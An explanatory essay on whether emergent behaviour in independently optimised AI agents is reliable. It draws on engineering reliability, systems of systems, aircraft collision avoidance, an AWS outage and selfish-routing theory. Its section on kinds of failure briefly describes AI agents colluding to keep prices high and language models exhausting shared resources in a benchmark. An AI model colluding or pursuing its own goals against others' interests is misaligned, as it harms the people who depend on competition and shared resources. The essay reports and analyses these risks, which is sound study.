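# How reliable is emergent behaviour? Independently optimised AI agents compared with centrally planned engineering

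## Central design, central control and emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that nobody designed into any of them. A traffic jam is an everyday example, since no driver sets out to cause one and examining a single car would not reveal it. Emergent behaviour matters for artificial intelligence because companies and private users now give work to agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the decisions and can use tools such as a browser or a firm's ordering system.

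An AI agent is independently optimised if its developer tuned or trained it for its own goal, and that goal did not include the behaviour of the larger system. This is the usual case, since developers build and test AI systems in isolation, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Such agents come from many developers and act for many owners. When they interact in a market, on a road or in a shared set of files, they form a system that nobody planned. By contrast, engineers designing an aircraft or a power station first decide what the whole must do, then design the parts accordingly.

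Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does what its users require, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Analysts of nuclear plants, for example, count a pump's failure to start separately from its failure to keep running, and they normally ask whether it would run for 24 hours. The definition assumes that somebody has stated the requirement. If nobody planned the system, there may be no stated requirement, and its reliability is then undefined until an observer decides what the system should do. Emergent behaviour can be welcome and a planned system can fail often, so "emergent" and "unreliable" are separate properties, and it takes evidence to establish how far they go together.

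### How planned engineering obtains reliability

In centrally planned engineering, one authority states what the finished system must do, and its engineers divide that requirement among the parts. The team building a pump, for example, knows how much water the pump must deliver and how often it may fail. The engineers also specify the interfaces, which define what passes between parts, including pressures, voltages, message formats and response deadlines. They add margins, for example by designing a beam to carry twice the expected load, because they know their estimates of load and strength are somewhat wrong. Then they test the assembled system, since some faults show up only when the parts run together.

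Simple arithmetic explains the division of requirements. Suppose a system has twenty parts in series, so it works only if every part works. If each part works with probability 0.99 and the parts fail independently, the system works with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. It fails nearly one time in five, even though most buyers would call each part good. For the system to reach 0.99, each part would have to reach about 0.9995, or one failure in 2,000. No supplier could work out that figure by studying its own part, because it depends on the requirement for the whole system and the number of other parts.

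Engineers usually compensate for an unreliable part by adding a spare. Suppose a system has two pumps but needs only one, and each fails with probability 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundredfold improvement over a single pump. But the pumps may share a cause of failure, such as a contaminated batch of oil, and then multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer. These are called correlated failures, or common-cause failures in nuclear engineering.

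The beta-factor model is the simplest way to account for them. As NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets it out, one splits a component's total failure probability Q into an independent part and a common part:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the fraction of failures that stem from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause takes out every component in the group at once. For two redundant components the probability of losing both is then about

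((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times the figure for independent pumps, even though nine in ten failures are still independent. A third pump hardly helps. If all failures were independent, the probability of losing all three pumps would be one in a million, but in the beta-factor model it is about 0.0010, because the term βQ is the same for any number of pumps.

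The model is crude because it ignores the case in which a shared cause disables two pumps out of three. The handbook reserves it for cases where data are scarce or a simple approach will do, and the commission's own plant models use a finer version that estimates separately how often exactly one, two or three components fail at once. It is harder to know which components belong in a group. Analysts look for components that share a design, manufacturer, environment, service conditions or maintenance. Components can fail together even when engineers have deliberately made them different. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of one feedwater system. The pumps had different drives to prevent them from failing together, but their subcomponents were similar enough that they still did. The NRC nevertheless advises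 against modelling such links explicitly because so few data exist, though it concedes that the omission may understate the risk.

The same reasoning applies even more strongly to software, because an exact copy of a program includes its design faults. If ten agents check one another's work but all run on the same language model and misread the same sentence, they offer much less protection than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would suggest. The value of β for such a group depends on the model and the task, and would have to be measured.

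### Three questions inside one word

People often call systems "centralised" or "decentralised" without distinguishing at least three questions: who designed the interactions, who makes decisions while the system is running, and whose goals the system serves.

Central design means that one body sets the rules for how the parts interact in advance. Central control means that one decision-maker directs the parts during operation. A system can have either without the other. Road traffic has a lot of central design, in the highway code, but almost no central control, because each driver chooses a route and a speed. A team of language-model agents may have central control but little central design. Its owner appoints a coordinator, an agent that assigns and checks the other agents' work, but may never have specified what one agent must tell another or what happens when two of them edit the same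 file. The team serves one owner, while drivers on a motorway serve thousands of private purposes and would still do so if a computer steered every car.

Systems engineers met these distinctions long before AI agents did much work. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed two tests for what he called a system of systems. Its components must be able to do useful work on their own if somebody takes the whole apart (operational independence), and they must in fact be run, at least partly, for their own purposes (managerial independence). Size, complexity and distance do not enter into it. A missile fails the tests, since its motor and its sensor are no use separately, while an air defence network passes if its radars and batteries can and do operate alone. Maier's examples, set against the three questions, look roughly like this:

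| System | Who designed the interactions | Who decides during operation | Whose goals it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional telephone network | Operators and strong standards bodies | The operator, through central direction of the nodes | The operator's |
| Integrated air defence | A military command | The command, though each battery can fight alone | The command's |
| The Internet | Voluntary standards bodies | Each network, which makes its own routing decisions | Each network's, and a shared interest in exchanging data |
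| A national economy | Nobody as a whole, though politics sets some rules | Firms and households | Those of the participants |

### From directed to virtual systems

The standard classification of systems of systems is based mainly on authority. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, a page in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), gives four types. In a *directed* system of systems, a central manager runs the whole for a specific purpose, and the components can operate independently but are normally subordinate to that purpose. An *acknowledged* one has recognised objectives, a manager and a budget, but the components keep their own owners, funds and goals, so the manager must negotiate every change. In a *collaborative* one, the participants agree on a purpose and cooperate more or less voluntarily. A *virtual* one has no central authority or agreed purpose, but large-scale behaviour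 still emerges and may be desirable.

Maier classed air defence as directed, the Internet as collaborative, and the World Wide Web and national economies as virtual. A population of shopping agents and pricing programs, each working for a different firm or customer, would also be virtual. Real systems mix these types and change from one to another. The Internet, for example, began under the direct control of a US defence agency.

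Someone who mistakes a collaborative system for a directed one will expect its components to act against their own interest when ordered to, and they mostly will not. Maier used the International Space Station as his example of a system caught between types. National agencies built its components with considerable independence, yet the components depended on one another so closely that the station could not stay in orbit without one particular Russian module, and NASA, the integrating organisation, had limited means of ensuring that it arrived. A consistent design would have needed either real authority over the suppliers or enough duplicated equipment for the station to survive the loss of any one contribution. The second option costs more, as independence always does on Maier's account, because components that can stand alone duplicate one another's functions.

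Some systems of systems go unclassified until something goes wrong, because nobody has had reason to notice that their parts are connected. SEBoK mentions the label "accidental" for them. People had little reason to think of the trading programs in the US stock markets as one system before the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

Each step of the planned method becomes harder along this range. There may be no authority to set requirements for the whole system, and any such requirements may conflict with those of the components' existing owners. An interface can stop working because one owner has updated a component for its own reasons. End-to-end tests need someone with the money and the right to run them, and components that change on different schedules may never stay unchanged long enough to test. SEBoK concludes that data from actual operation,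 or estimates from models, are often the only good measure of such a system's performance. This is a problem for dangerous systems, because operating them is then also how they are tested.

The designer is left mostly with the interfaces between components, and Maier argued that there is nothing else to design when the components are highly independent. His example of restraint is the MPEG video standard, which specifies how a device must decompress a video stream but not how to compress it. Equipment from different makers works together, and the makers have a reason to take part because they can still compete on compression. Central design therefore need not cover the whole system, and a designer who tries to specify more than the participants will accept may fail to settle anything.

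### Two general arguments

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that interaction itself causes accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow described systems by two properties. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see, for instance because two subsystems share a pipe. Coupling is tight when one event follows another quickly and operators have little time to stop and think. He argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and the trouble will spread before operators can correct their misreading of it. Perrow called such accidents normal, even if rare, because they follow from the structure of the system. He added that safety devices can make matters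 worse, since each is another part that can interact with the rest.

This does not justify leaving systems unplanned. Most of Perrow's cases were planned systems with a single owner and a staffed control room. Perrow also argues that complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate, whereas tight coupling requires them to obey a central plan promptly, so a system with both needs two incompatible kinds of organisation.

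Critics have replied that the theory is hard to test, because an analyst can usually find hidden complexity after an accident. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which looked hazardous in just the way Perrow described. They found very good safety records, which they credited to training, redundancy and a habit of letting whoever knew most at the time decide. Perrow's two properties seem more useful for deciding where to look for hazards than for predicting how often accidents will occur.

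There are economic and technical arguments for decentralisation. Friedrich Hayek made the economic one in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know about a particular machine, a half-empty ship or a local shortage, and that much of it goes out of date before anyone could report it to a planner. Prices let these people adjust to one another anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or a new use has appeared. The argument holds as far as the price carries the relevant information. It is weaker where one person's action harms others in a way that no price reflects, as when one more car slows traffic on a crowded road.

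Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, made the technical case for decentralised networks in the early 1960s. He wanted a military communications network that would survive a nuclear attack, and a network with one central switch fails if that switch is destroyed. Baran proposed a mesh in which every station connects to several neighbours and passes on each block of data by whatever route still works. His simulations suggested that three or four times the minimum number of links would keep most surviving stations in contact even after heavy losses.

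Maier compared the Internet, which resembles Baran's design, with the telephone system. In principle the Internet should adapt locally to trouble and resist failures of the whole network, but both systems had proved vulnerable. Telephone networks suffered wide-area blackouts. The Internet's protocols turned out to be very prone to collective effects, and engineers had to choose their parameters carefully to keep the network from collapsing under congestion. The protocols also rely on nodes behaving properly, so a node that misbehaves, by accident or on purpose, can do disproportionate damage. Removing the single switch had removed one kind of failure, but the stations were still exposed to weaknesses in the rules they all followed.

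Both versions are arguments about who should decide during operation, and both still rely on design. Baran specified in detail how every station should forward messages, and Hayek's traders depend on laws of property and contract that they did not negotiate themselves. Evidence that decentralised control works when interactions are well designed therefore does not show that it works when nobody has designed them.

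### Kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Two further kinds of failure concern how failures spread and do not depend on the agents' goals.

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to achieve it because their actions do not fit together.
- Conflict: agents with different but overlapping goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
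- Collusion: agents cooperate where others need them to compete, as when sellers keep prices high.
- Cascade: one part's fault or reaction triggers the next part's.
- Correlated failure: several parts fail together because they share a cause.

"Conflict" here includes the exhaustion of a shared resource as well as open hostility. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the fifteen models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

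To study miscoordination, they ran a small experiment of their own. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and another to move left, following Indian convention. A separate vision model described road scenes to both. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Each specialised model had learned a rule that works wherever everyone else follows it. The experiment shows how training each part for its own setting can make the combination worse. But the experimenters chose two rules that clash, so the result can't be used to estimate how often real agents would clash, and the model is long out of date.

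Agents that share a goal and can talk to each other can avoid miscoordination by having one announce its move and the others follow, since none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to shrink as capabilities grow, except where there is no time to talk or talking takes too many resources. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, because there the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome that others want, and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

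## Two centrally designed systems: aircraft collision avoidance and a cloud outage

The crews of two aircraft on a collision course both want to avoid a collision, but they have less than a minute to agree on who climbs and who descends. If both climb, they may still collide. Aviation authorities set the rules for coordinating in advance and require large passenger aircraft to carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby traffic and advises the pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. The system is centrally designed, but each aircraft works out its own advice without direction from a computer on the ground.

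Engineers began work on collision avoidance equipment after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. The US Congress made it compulsory after two more collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and over Cerritos, California, in 1986. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that the first commercial units flew in 1990 and that more than 25,000 aircraft carried one by 2007. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which published the article, helped develop TCAS and produced most of the risk estimates that follow.

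### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

When both aircraft carry TCAS, an encounter goes through these steps:

1. Once a second, each unit sends out a radio query. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude and, in newer models, an address number unique to the aircraft. The unit works out the distance from the time the reply takes.
2. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate how long the aircraft have until they are closest. Two airliners 12 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 48 seconds.
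3. At 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the crew hear "traffic, traffic" and start looking for the other aircraft. At 15 to 35 seconds they receive a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb".
4. To choose the direction, the unit projects both a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and that the other aircraft flies straight on. It takes the direction that leaves more vertical distance, then the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough.
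5. The unit sends its choice to the other aircraft, whose unit then takes the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice and the other reverses.

The tie-break in favour of the lower address number is arbitrary, but it works because every unit follows it. A manufacturer tuning its own units in isolation would have had no reason to favour the lower number over the higher one. The two driving models in Hammond and colleagues' experiment lacked this kind of shared convention.

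TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. It advises only vertical manoeuvres because its antenna measures direction too coarsely for it to advise left or right turns. It also leaves the flying to the pilots, who may know about terrain or weather that it cannot detect.

### Measuring the remaining risk

Jet transports suffer about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, which is far too few to compare one version of TCAS with another. Lincoln Laboratory therefore simulates encounters. Its engineers extracted close encounters from thousands of hours of radar recordings, described them statistically, and drew random new encounters from that description. They ran each one without TCAS and again with it, using the same certified software that aircraft carry. Then they counted near collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally,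 and calculated a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with TCAS) / P(near collision without TCAS)

For European airspace, Kuchar and Drumm give a risk ratio of about 0.02 if both crews follow the advice, a fiftyfold reduction in risk. If one crew does not respond, the ratio rises to 0.23, only about a fourfold reduction.

The lower figure is thus a best case, and radar recordings around Boston in 2005 and 2006 suggest that practice fell well short of it. Only 13% of pilots' responses to climb advisories were as prompt and as strong as the TCAS calculation assumes. In 63% of cases the pilots went the right way but too slowly or too gently, and in 24% they went the wrong way. Some of these pilots probably saw the other aircraft and judged the advice unnecessary. In its booklet on TCAS, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a rougher overall estimate that the system reduces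 near collisions by more than 90%, though it will also cause a few.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft that both carried TCAS collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. One aircraft was a Russian Tupolev taking 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots. In Zurich, a single controller was moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alarm and his main telephone system, and a German controller who saw the danger tried three times to call him without success. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study of the accident, gives this sequence:

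| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the 757 to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757's crew report their descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen |
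| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot objected that the TCAS advisory was to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Each crew was following the procedures it had learned. The Tupolev's operations manual put the controller's instructions first and called TCAS an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, which could be read as also putting the controller first. The 757 operator's manual clearly required crews to follow the advisory.

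The two TCAS units had therefore interacted as specified and chosen opposite directions. But operators had no common rule for what a crew should do if TCAS and a controller disagreed. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, listed incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the systemic causes. Another was that the Zurich centre's management had for years tolerated a night shift in which one controller worked while the other rested.

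TCAS might still have prevented the collision by reversing its advice, since the Tupolev was descending anyway and the 757's crew were doing what TCAS advised. The version then in use allowed a reversal only if four conditions held:

- The aircraft with the lower address had to start it.
- The software had to predict that the current advice would fail.
- It had to predict that the reversed advice would work.
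- The aircraft had to be at least 100 feet apart vertically.

The Tupolev had the lower address, but its unit projected the aircraft's path as if the crew were climbing as advised. On that false assumption the two aircraft would miss each other, so the projection showed no need for a reversal until the last few seconds. Kuchar and Drumm found that giving the 757 priority would probably not have helped either, because the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically as they descended together.

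Researchers funded by Eurocontrol, the European air navigation organisation, proposed that TCAS check whether an aircraft was moving as advised and drop the 100-foot condition. Lincoln Laboratory tested the proposal on simulated encounters in which one crew disobeys. The proposal increased vertical separation in 92% of the encounters it affected. It turned a near collision into a miss in 22% of them and a miss into a near collision in 2%. The next version of TCAS, 7.1, therefore permits more reversals. The International Civil Aviation Organization also rewrote its procedures to require crews to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

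### ACAS X: advice from a table

Version 7.1 fixed one weakness in a large set of hand-written rules. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, argue that making the system robust requires a more basic change, because the rules assume that pilots respond in one standard way, while radar recordings show that their responses vary widely. They describe a successor, ACAS X, which looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated in advance.

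The calculation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. Each state includes variables such as the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time left. The model may have as many as 10 million states. For each state and possible advisory, it gives the probability of every next state, allowing for pilots who react late or not at all. The designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerting the crew, strengthening the advice or reversing it.

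Dynamic programming then finds the cheapest action for every state by working backwards from the moment of potential collision. Let J₀(s) be the cost of ending in state s, which is large for a near collision and zero otherwise. With t steps left, the lowest expected cost is

Jₜ(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Jₜ₋₁(s′) ]

where a is an action, c(s, a) is its immediate cost, and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. Take some invented numbers. A near collision costs 10,000 and an alert costs 10. In a certain state, one step before the end, the chance of a near collision is 0.01 without an alert and 0.002 with advice to climb. Giving no alert has an expected cost of 100, whereas the climb costs 10 + 20 = 30, so the table stores "climb" and the value 30. States one step earlier use that 30 in their own sums. If the chance without an alert had been only 0.0005, the expected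 cost would have been 5, less than the price of the alert itself, and the table would have stored "no alert".

Working backwards lets the computer account for every possible trajectory without listing them all. The calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system updates its estimate of the encounter once a second and looks up the best action. Some of the results surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the table sometimes delays the alert because waiting may show which will end up higher. On large aircraft, ACAS X keeps the same coordination messages and tie-break as TCAS, because aircraft using the two systems will share airspace for years.

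In simulation, a development version had a risk ratio of 0.0480, against 0.0896 for TCAS, and issued 40% fewer alerts. The risk ratio was about 46% lower, though the article gives the reduction as 47% in one place and 54% in another. The simulated encounters were different from those in Kuchar and Drumm, so the 0.0480 is not comparable with the earlier 0.02. The new table did worse than TCAS on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, where it issued 38% more alerts, because its designers had not explicitly included such approaches in the model. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), the laboratory was still developing and testing ACAS X in July 2025.

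### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from data centres grouped into regions. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its Northern Virginia region had a long outage that began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the cause to an unlucky order of events among automated programs that AWS had designed to work together.

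Other programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. The addresses change as AWS adds machines and replaces broken ones, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner periodically makes a new plan of which machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each pick up the latest plan and write it into the directory. The copies run independently at separate sites so that updates continue if one fails.

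Shortly before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but while it worked through its list of addresses, the Planner produced many newer plans and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The second Enactor then started its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At about the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and, because its initial check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one. The clean-up deleted the old plan while it was in use, and the directory entry for DynamoDB went blank. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to intervene manually.

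Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of several processes finishes first. Checking a plan's age, retrying after a delay and deleting old plans are all sensible. The blank entry was emergent behaviour in the full sense, yet it arose in a system with one owner and one design. AWS had used three Enactors to guard against the loss of any one, but this also made it possible for them to interfere with each other, which is the danger Perrow saw in safety devices.

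The fault then spread to services that needed DynamoDB, including EC2, which rents out virtual machines. EC2 manages its physical servers through leases, which it uses DynamoDB to renew every few minutes. Virtual machines that were already running carried on, but more and more servers lost their leases, and EC2 could not start new machines on those servers. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 a.m., the lease managers had so many servers to process that attempts to set up new leases timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting selected lease managers, and by 5:28 a.m. all the servers had leases.

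By then a backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual machines started without working connections. As a result, the health checks of AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, alternated between failure and success. The automation kept taking healthy equipment out of service and putting it back. Some applications lost so much capacity that their users could not connect. Engineers stopped the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m.

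DynamoDB was down for less than three hours. The region took about fourteen and a half hours to recover, until 2:20 p.m., and some clusters in Redshift, a data-warehouse service, stayed unavailable until 4:05 the next morning. A cascade can last much longer than its trigger because each service restarts with a backlog of work that built up while it was down.

The outage also exposed a shared cause of failure that regional separation should have removed. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every region could not use one common type of login to run queries, because a defect made the software look up user groups in Northern Virginia. By contrast, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach them.

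AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race condition before turning them on again. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, a new test of lease recovery, and a control that slows incoming work as queues grow. Most of these changes were still only planned when AWS published its summary.

### Highly optimized tolerance

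In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described a general pattern, which they called highly optimized tolerance, that helps explain such failures. A designer with a limited budget protects a system against expected disturbances. The system then handles those very well but may be fragile to unexpected ones and to flaws in its design.

Their main example is an idealised forest. Its owner wants as many trees as possible to survive, and sparks fall more often in some places than in others. The best design concentrates firebreaks where sparks are common, and it preserves far more timber than random planting would. But if the sparks start to fall elsewhere, or one firebreak has a gap, a single fire can destroy a very large area.

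A simpler version of the argument needs only a budget R, which the designer divides among possible disturbances. Disturbance i occurs with frequency pᵢ and causes a loss lᵢ, which falls as the designer spends more, rᵢ, on protection against it. The task is to

minimise Σ pᵢ lᵢ, subject to Σ rᵢ = R

If the loss is 1/rᵢ, the best spending is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. Suppose one disturbance happens every year and another once a century, and the budget is 11. The designer spends 10 on the common one and 1 on the rare one, for an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 a year. Splitting the budget evenly would give about 0.18. If the rare disturbance starts to happen every year too, the optimised design loses 1.1 a year and the even split loses 0.36.

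The extra ACAS X alerts on parallel runways fit this pattern, as the table handled encounters in its model very well and those outside it less well. AWS's support centre is another example. It moved to a second region during the outage, as designed. It was also designed to bypass a subsystem that holds account data if requests to that subsystem failed. But the subsystem kept responding, and its invalid responses locked out legitimate customers.

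The theory fits the Enactors less well. Nobody at AWS had judged the race condition an acceptable risk, because nobody knew it was there. In Carlson and Doyle's model, such hidden flaws can do great damage in an optimised system, but the model does not help an engineer find them beforehand.

Faults in other planned systems disrupted several US organisations within a few days in November 2026. Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, summarises Microsoft's preliminary account of its outage. A hidden defect from a July update combined with a sharp rise in traffic while 14% of capacity was already missing. Automatic failover then moved users from failing servers to the remaining ones, overloading those too. More than 80% of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* describes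 a nationwide halt to flights after a new FAA router flooded a network, and a failure at the software firm Workday during a disaster recovery test.

Officials had no evidence that the faults were connected, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). The findings were still provisional on 18 November. The FAA had not yet published the cause of the router failure, and Microsoft's final report was due two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*.

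### What one owner makes possible

AWS ran every component in the chain, so its engineers could work out the order of the slow Enactor's write and the other Enactor's deletion and identify the cause. They could also turn off the faulty automation in every region without asking anyone's permission. AWS has committed to publishing a summary after major outages, covering the scope, the contributing factors and the actions taken, but outsiders still depend on what the company chooses to include. The October summary does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow or give the number of affected customers.

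Aviation has many owners, but its authorities can require all of them to hand over records and meet standards. The Überlingen investigators combined flight recorder data, cockpit recordings, TCAS memory, radio traffic and radar tracks from several organisations into a single timeline. A binding fix took much longer than at AWS because it required international agreement and new software in thousands of aircraft. A near collision in Japan had revealed the reversal problem in 2001, a year before the accident. The standard for version 7.1 followed only in June 2008, and the FAA expected the first units in service in 2010 or 2011, with older versions still in use wherever the rules allowed them.

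## Road traffic: self-chosen routes and adaptive cruise control

Drivers choose their own routes. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen gap behind the one ahead, and carmakers tune it mainly for the safety and comfort of the people inside that car. In both cases, researchers can quantify the difference between what these separate choices produce and what a planner could achieve.

### Braess's paradox

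In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can lengthen every driver's trip. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, some through town A and the rest through town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End are wide and take 45 minutes however many cars use them.

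Each route has one narrow road and one wide one, so the drivers split evenly and every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. This is an equilibrium, meaning that no driver can shorten their trip by changing only their own route.

Now the road authority opens a link from A to B that takes practically no time to cross. Even if all 4,000 drivers take the narrow road from Start to A, that road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes from Start to B, so every driver goes to A first. For the same reason, every driver at A crosses the link and takes the narrow road from B to End. The trip now takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to one of the old routes would need 85.

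A planner who could assign routes would use the link sparingly. If y cars use each narrow road, then 4,000 − y cars use each wide one, and the total time in minutes is

2 × y²/100 + 2 × 45 × (4,000 − y)

This is smallest at y = 2,250, which means that 500 drivers cross the link.

| | Drivers through A only | Drivers through B only | Drivers using the link | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
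| No link | 2,000 | 2,000 | – | 65 |
| Link, drivers choose | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 80 |
| Link, planner assigns | 1,750 | 1,750 | 500 | 64.7 |

The link saves the average driver about 19 seconds when traffic is routed optimally, but adds 15 minutes to everyone's trip when drivers choose their own routes.

The planner's solution would not last without enforcement. The 500 drivers on the link take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 take 67.5, so each of the 3,500 would want to switch. An authority could control every car centrally, or it could charge a toll, which is a form of central design. One more car on a narrow road carrying 2,250 others delays each of them by a hundredth of a minute, or 22.5 minutes in all, and its driver has no reason to take this into account. If the authority charges a toll on each narrow road that drivers consider as bad as 22.5 minutes of delay, every route is as bad for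 them as 90 minutes of travel, and nobody gains by leaving the planner's pattern. The authority must know the delay formulas and how much drivers value their time, but it need not direct anyone. It could also just close the link, which would give up only the 19 seconds.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a system loses when its participants choose for themselves. In routing, it is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total a planner could achieve. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the ratio in 1999. In the example above, the ratio is 80/64.7, or about 1.24.

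Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that drivers who choose their own routes take, on average, at most 4/3 as long as they would under the best central plan, provided the delay on every road is linear, meaning each extra car adds the same amount. *A sensitivity analysis for the price of anarchy in non-atomic congestion games* (2020) notes in its review of this research that the bound holds for a network of any shape. The economist Arthur Pigou gave an example in 1920 that reaches the bound with only two roads. One always takes a minute, and the other takes x/1,000 minutes when x of the 1,000 drivers use it. All the drivers take the second road because it is never slower, and each spends a minute. A planner would send half of them down each road, for an average of 45 seconds.

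The proof compares two numbers of cars on each road, f at equilibrium and g in the planner's pattern. With a delay of ax + b when x cars use the road, it runs in outline as follows:

1. At equilibrium every driver is already on a fastest route. If the delays stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, moving everyone to the planner's pattern would save no time.
2. The delays do change, and this is the planner's only source of savings. On each road, the saving compared with the frozen delays is ag(f − g). This is largest when g is half of f, so it is at most af²/4, which is no more than a quarter of all the time that drivers spend on that road at equilibrium.
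3. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium total is at most the planner's total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore at most 4/3 of the planner's.

Steeper delays raise the worst-case ratio because the last few cars on a crowded road then delay the other drivers much more. Suppose the second road in Pigou's example takes (x/1,000)⁴ minutes. All 1,000 drivers still choose it and take a minute each. A planner would send only 669 of them that way. Those drivers would take about 12 seconds each, and the average for all drivers would fall to 28 seconds. The ratio is now 2.15. The fourth power is realistic because a standard formula in US traffic engineering uses it. If delay grows as traffic to the power β, the worst ratio grows roughly in proportion to β/ln β, so no single bound covers every road.

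Still, this is an unusually well-behaved failure. An engineer who knows the delay formulas can calculate the loss before anyone builds the road, and for linear delays can rule out a loss of more than a third without even seeing the map. Several assumptions make this possible:

- Each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. If each participant is large enough to affect the delays alone, the bound for linear delays rises from 4/3 to 5/2, as *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) reports.
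- Drivers reach an equilibrium. In this model they do if they switch one at a time, because every switch to a faster route lowers a single quantity that cannot fall forever. Learning agents in other settings may never settle.
- Their choices are accurate. If drivers put up with routes that take up to a fraction ε longer than the best one, the same proof gives 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε). A tolerance of 10% therefore raises the bound from 1.33 to 1.52. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008) gives examples in which the loss is as large as this formula allows.
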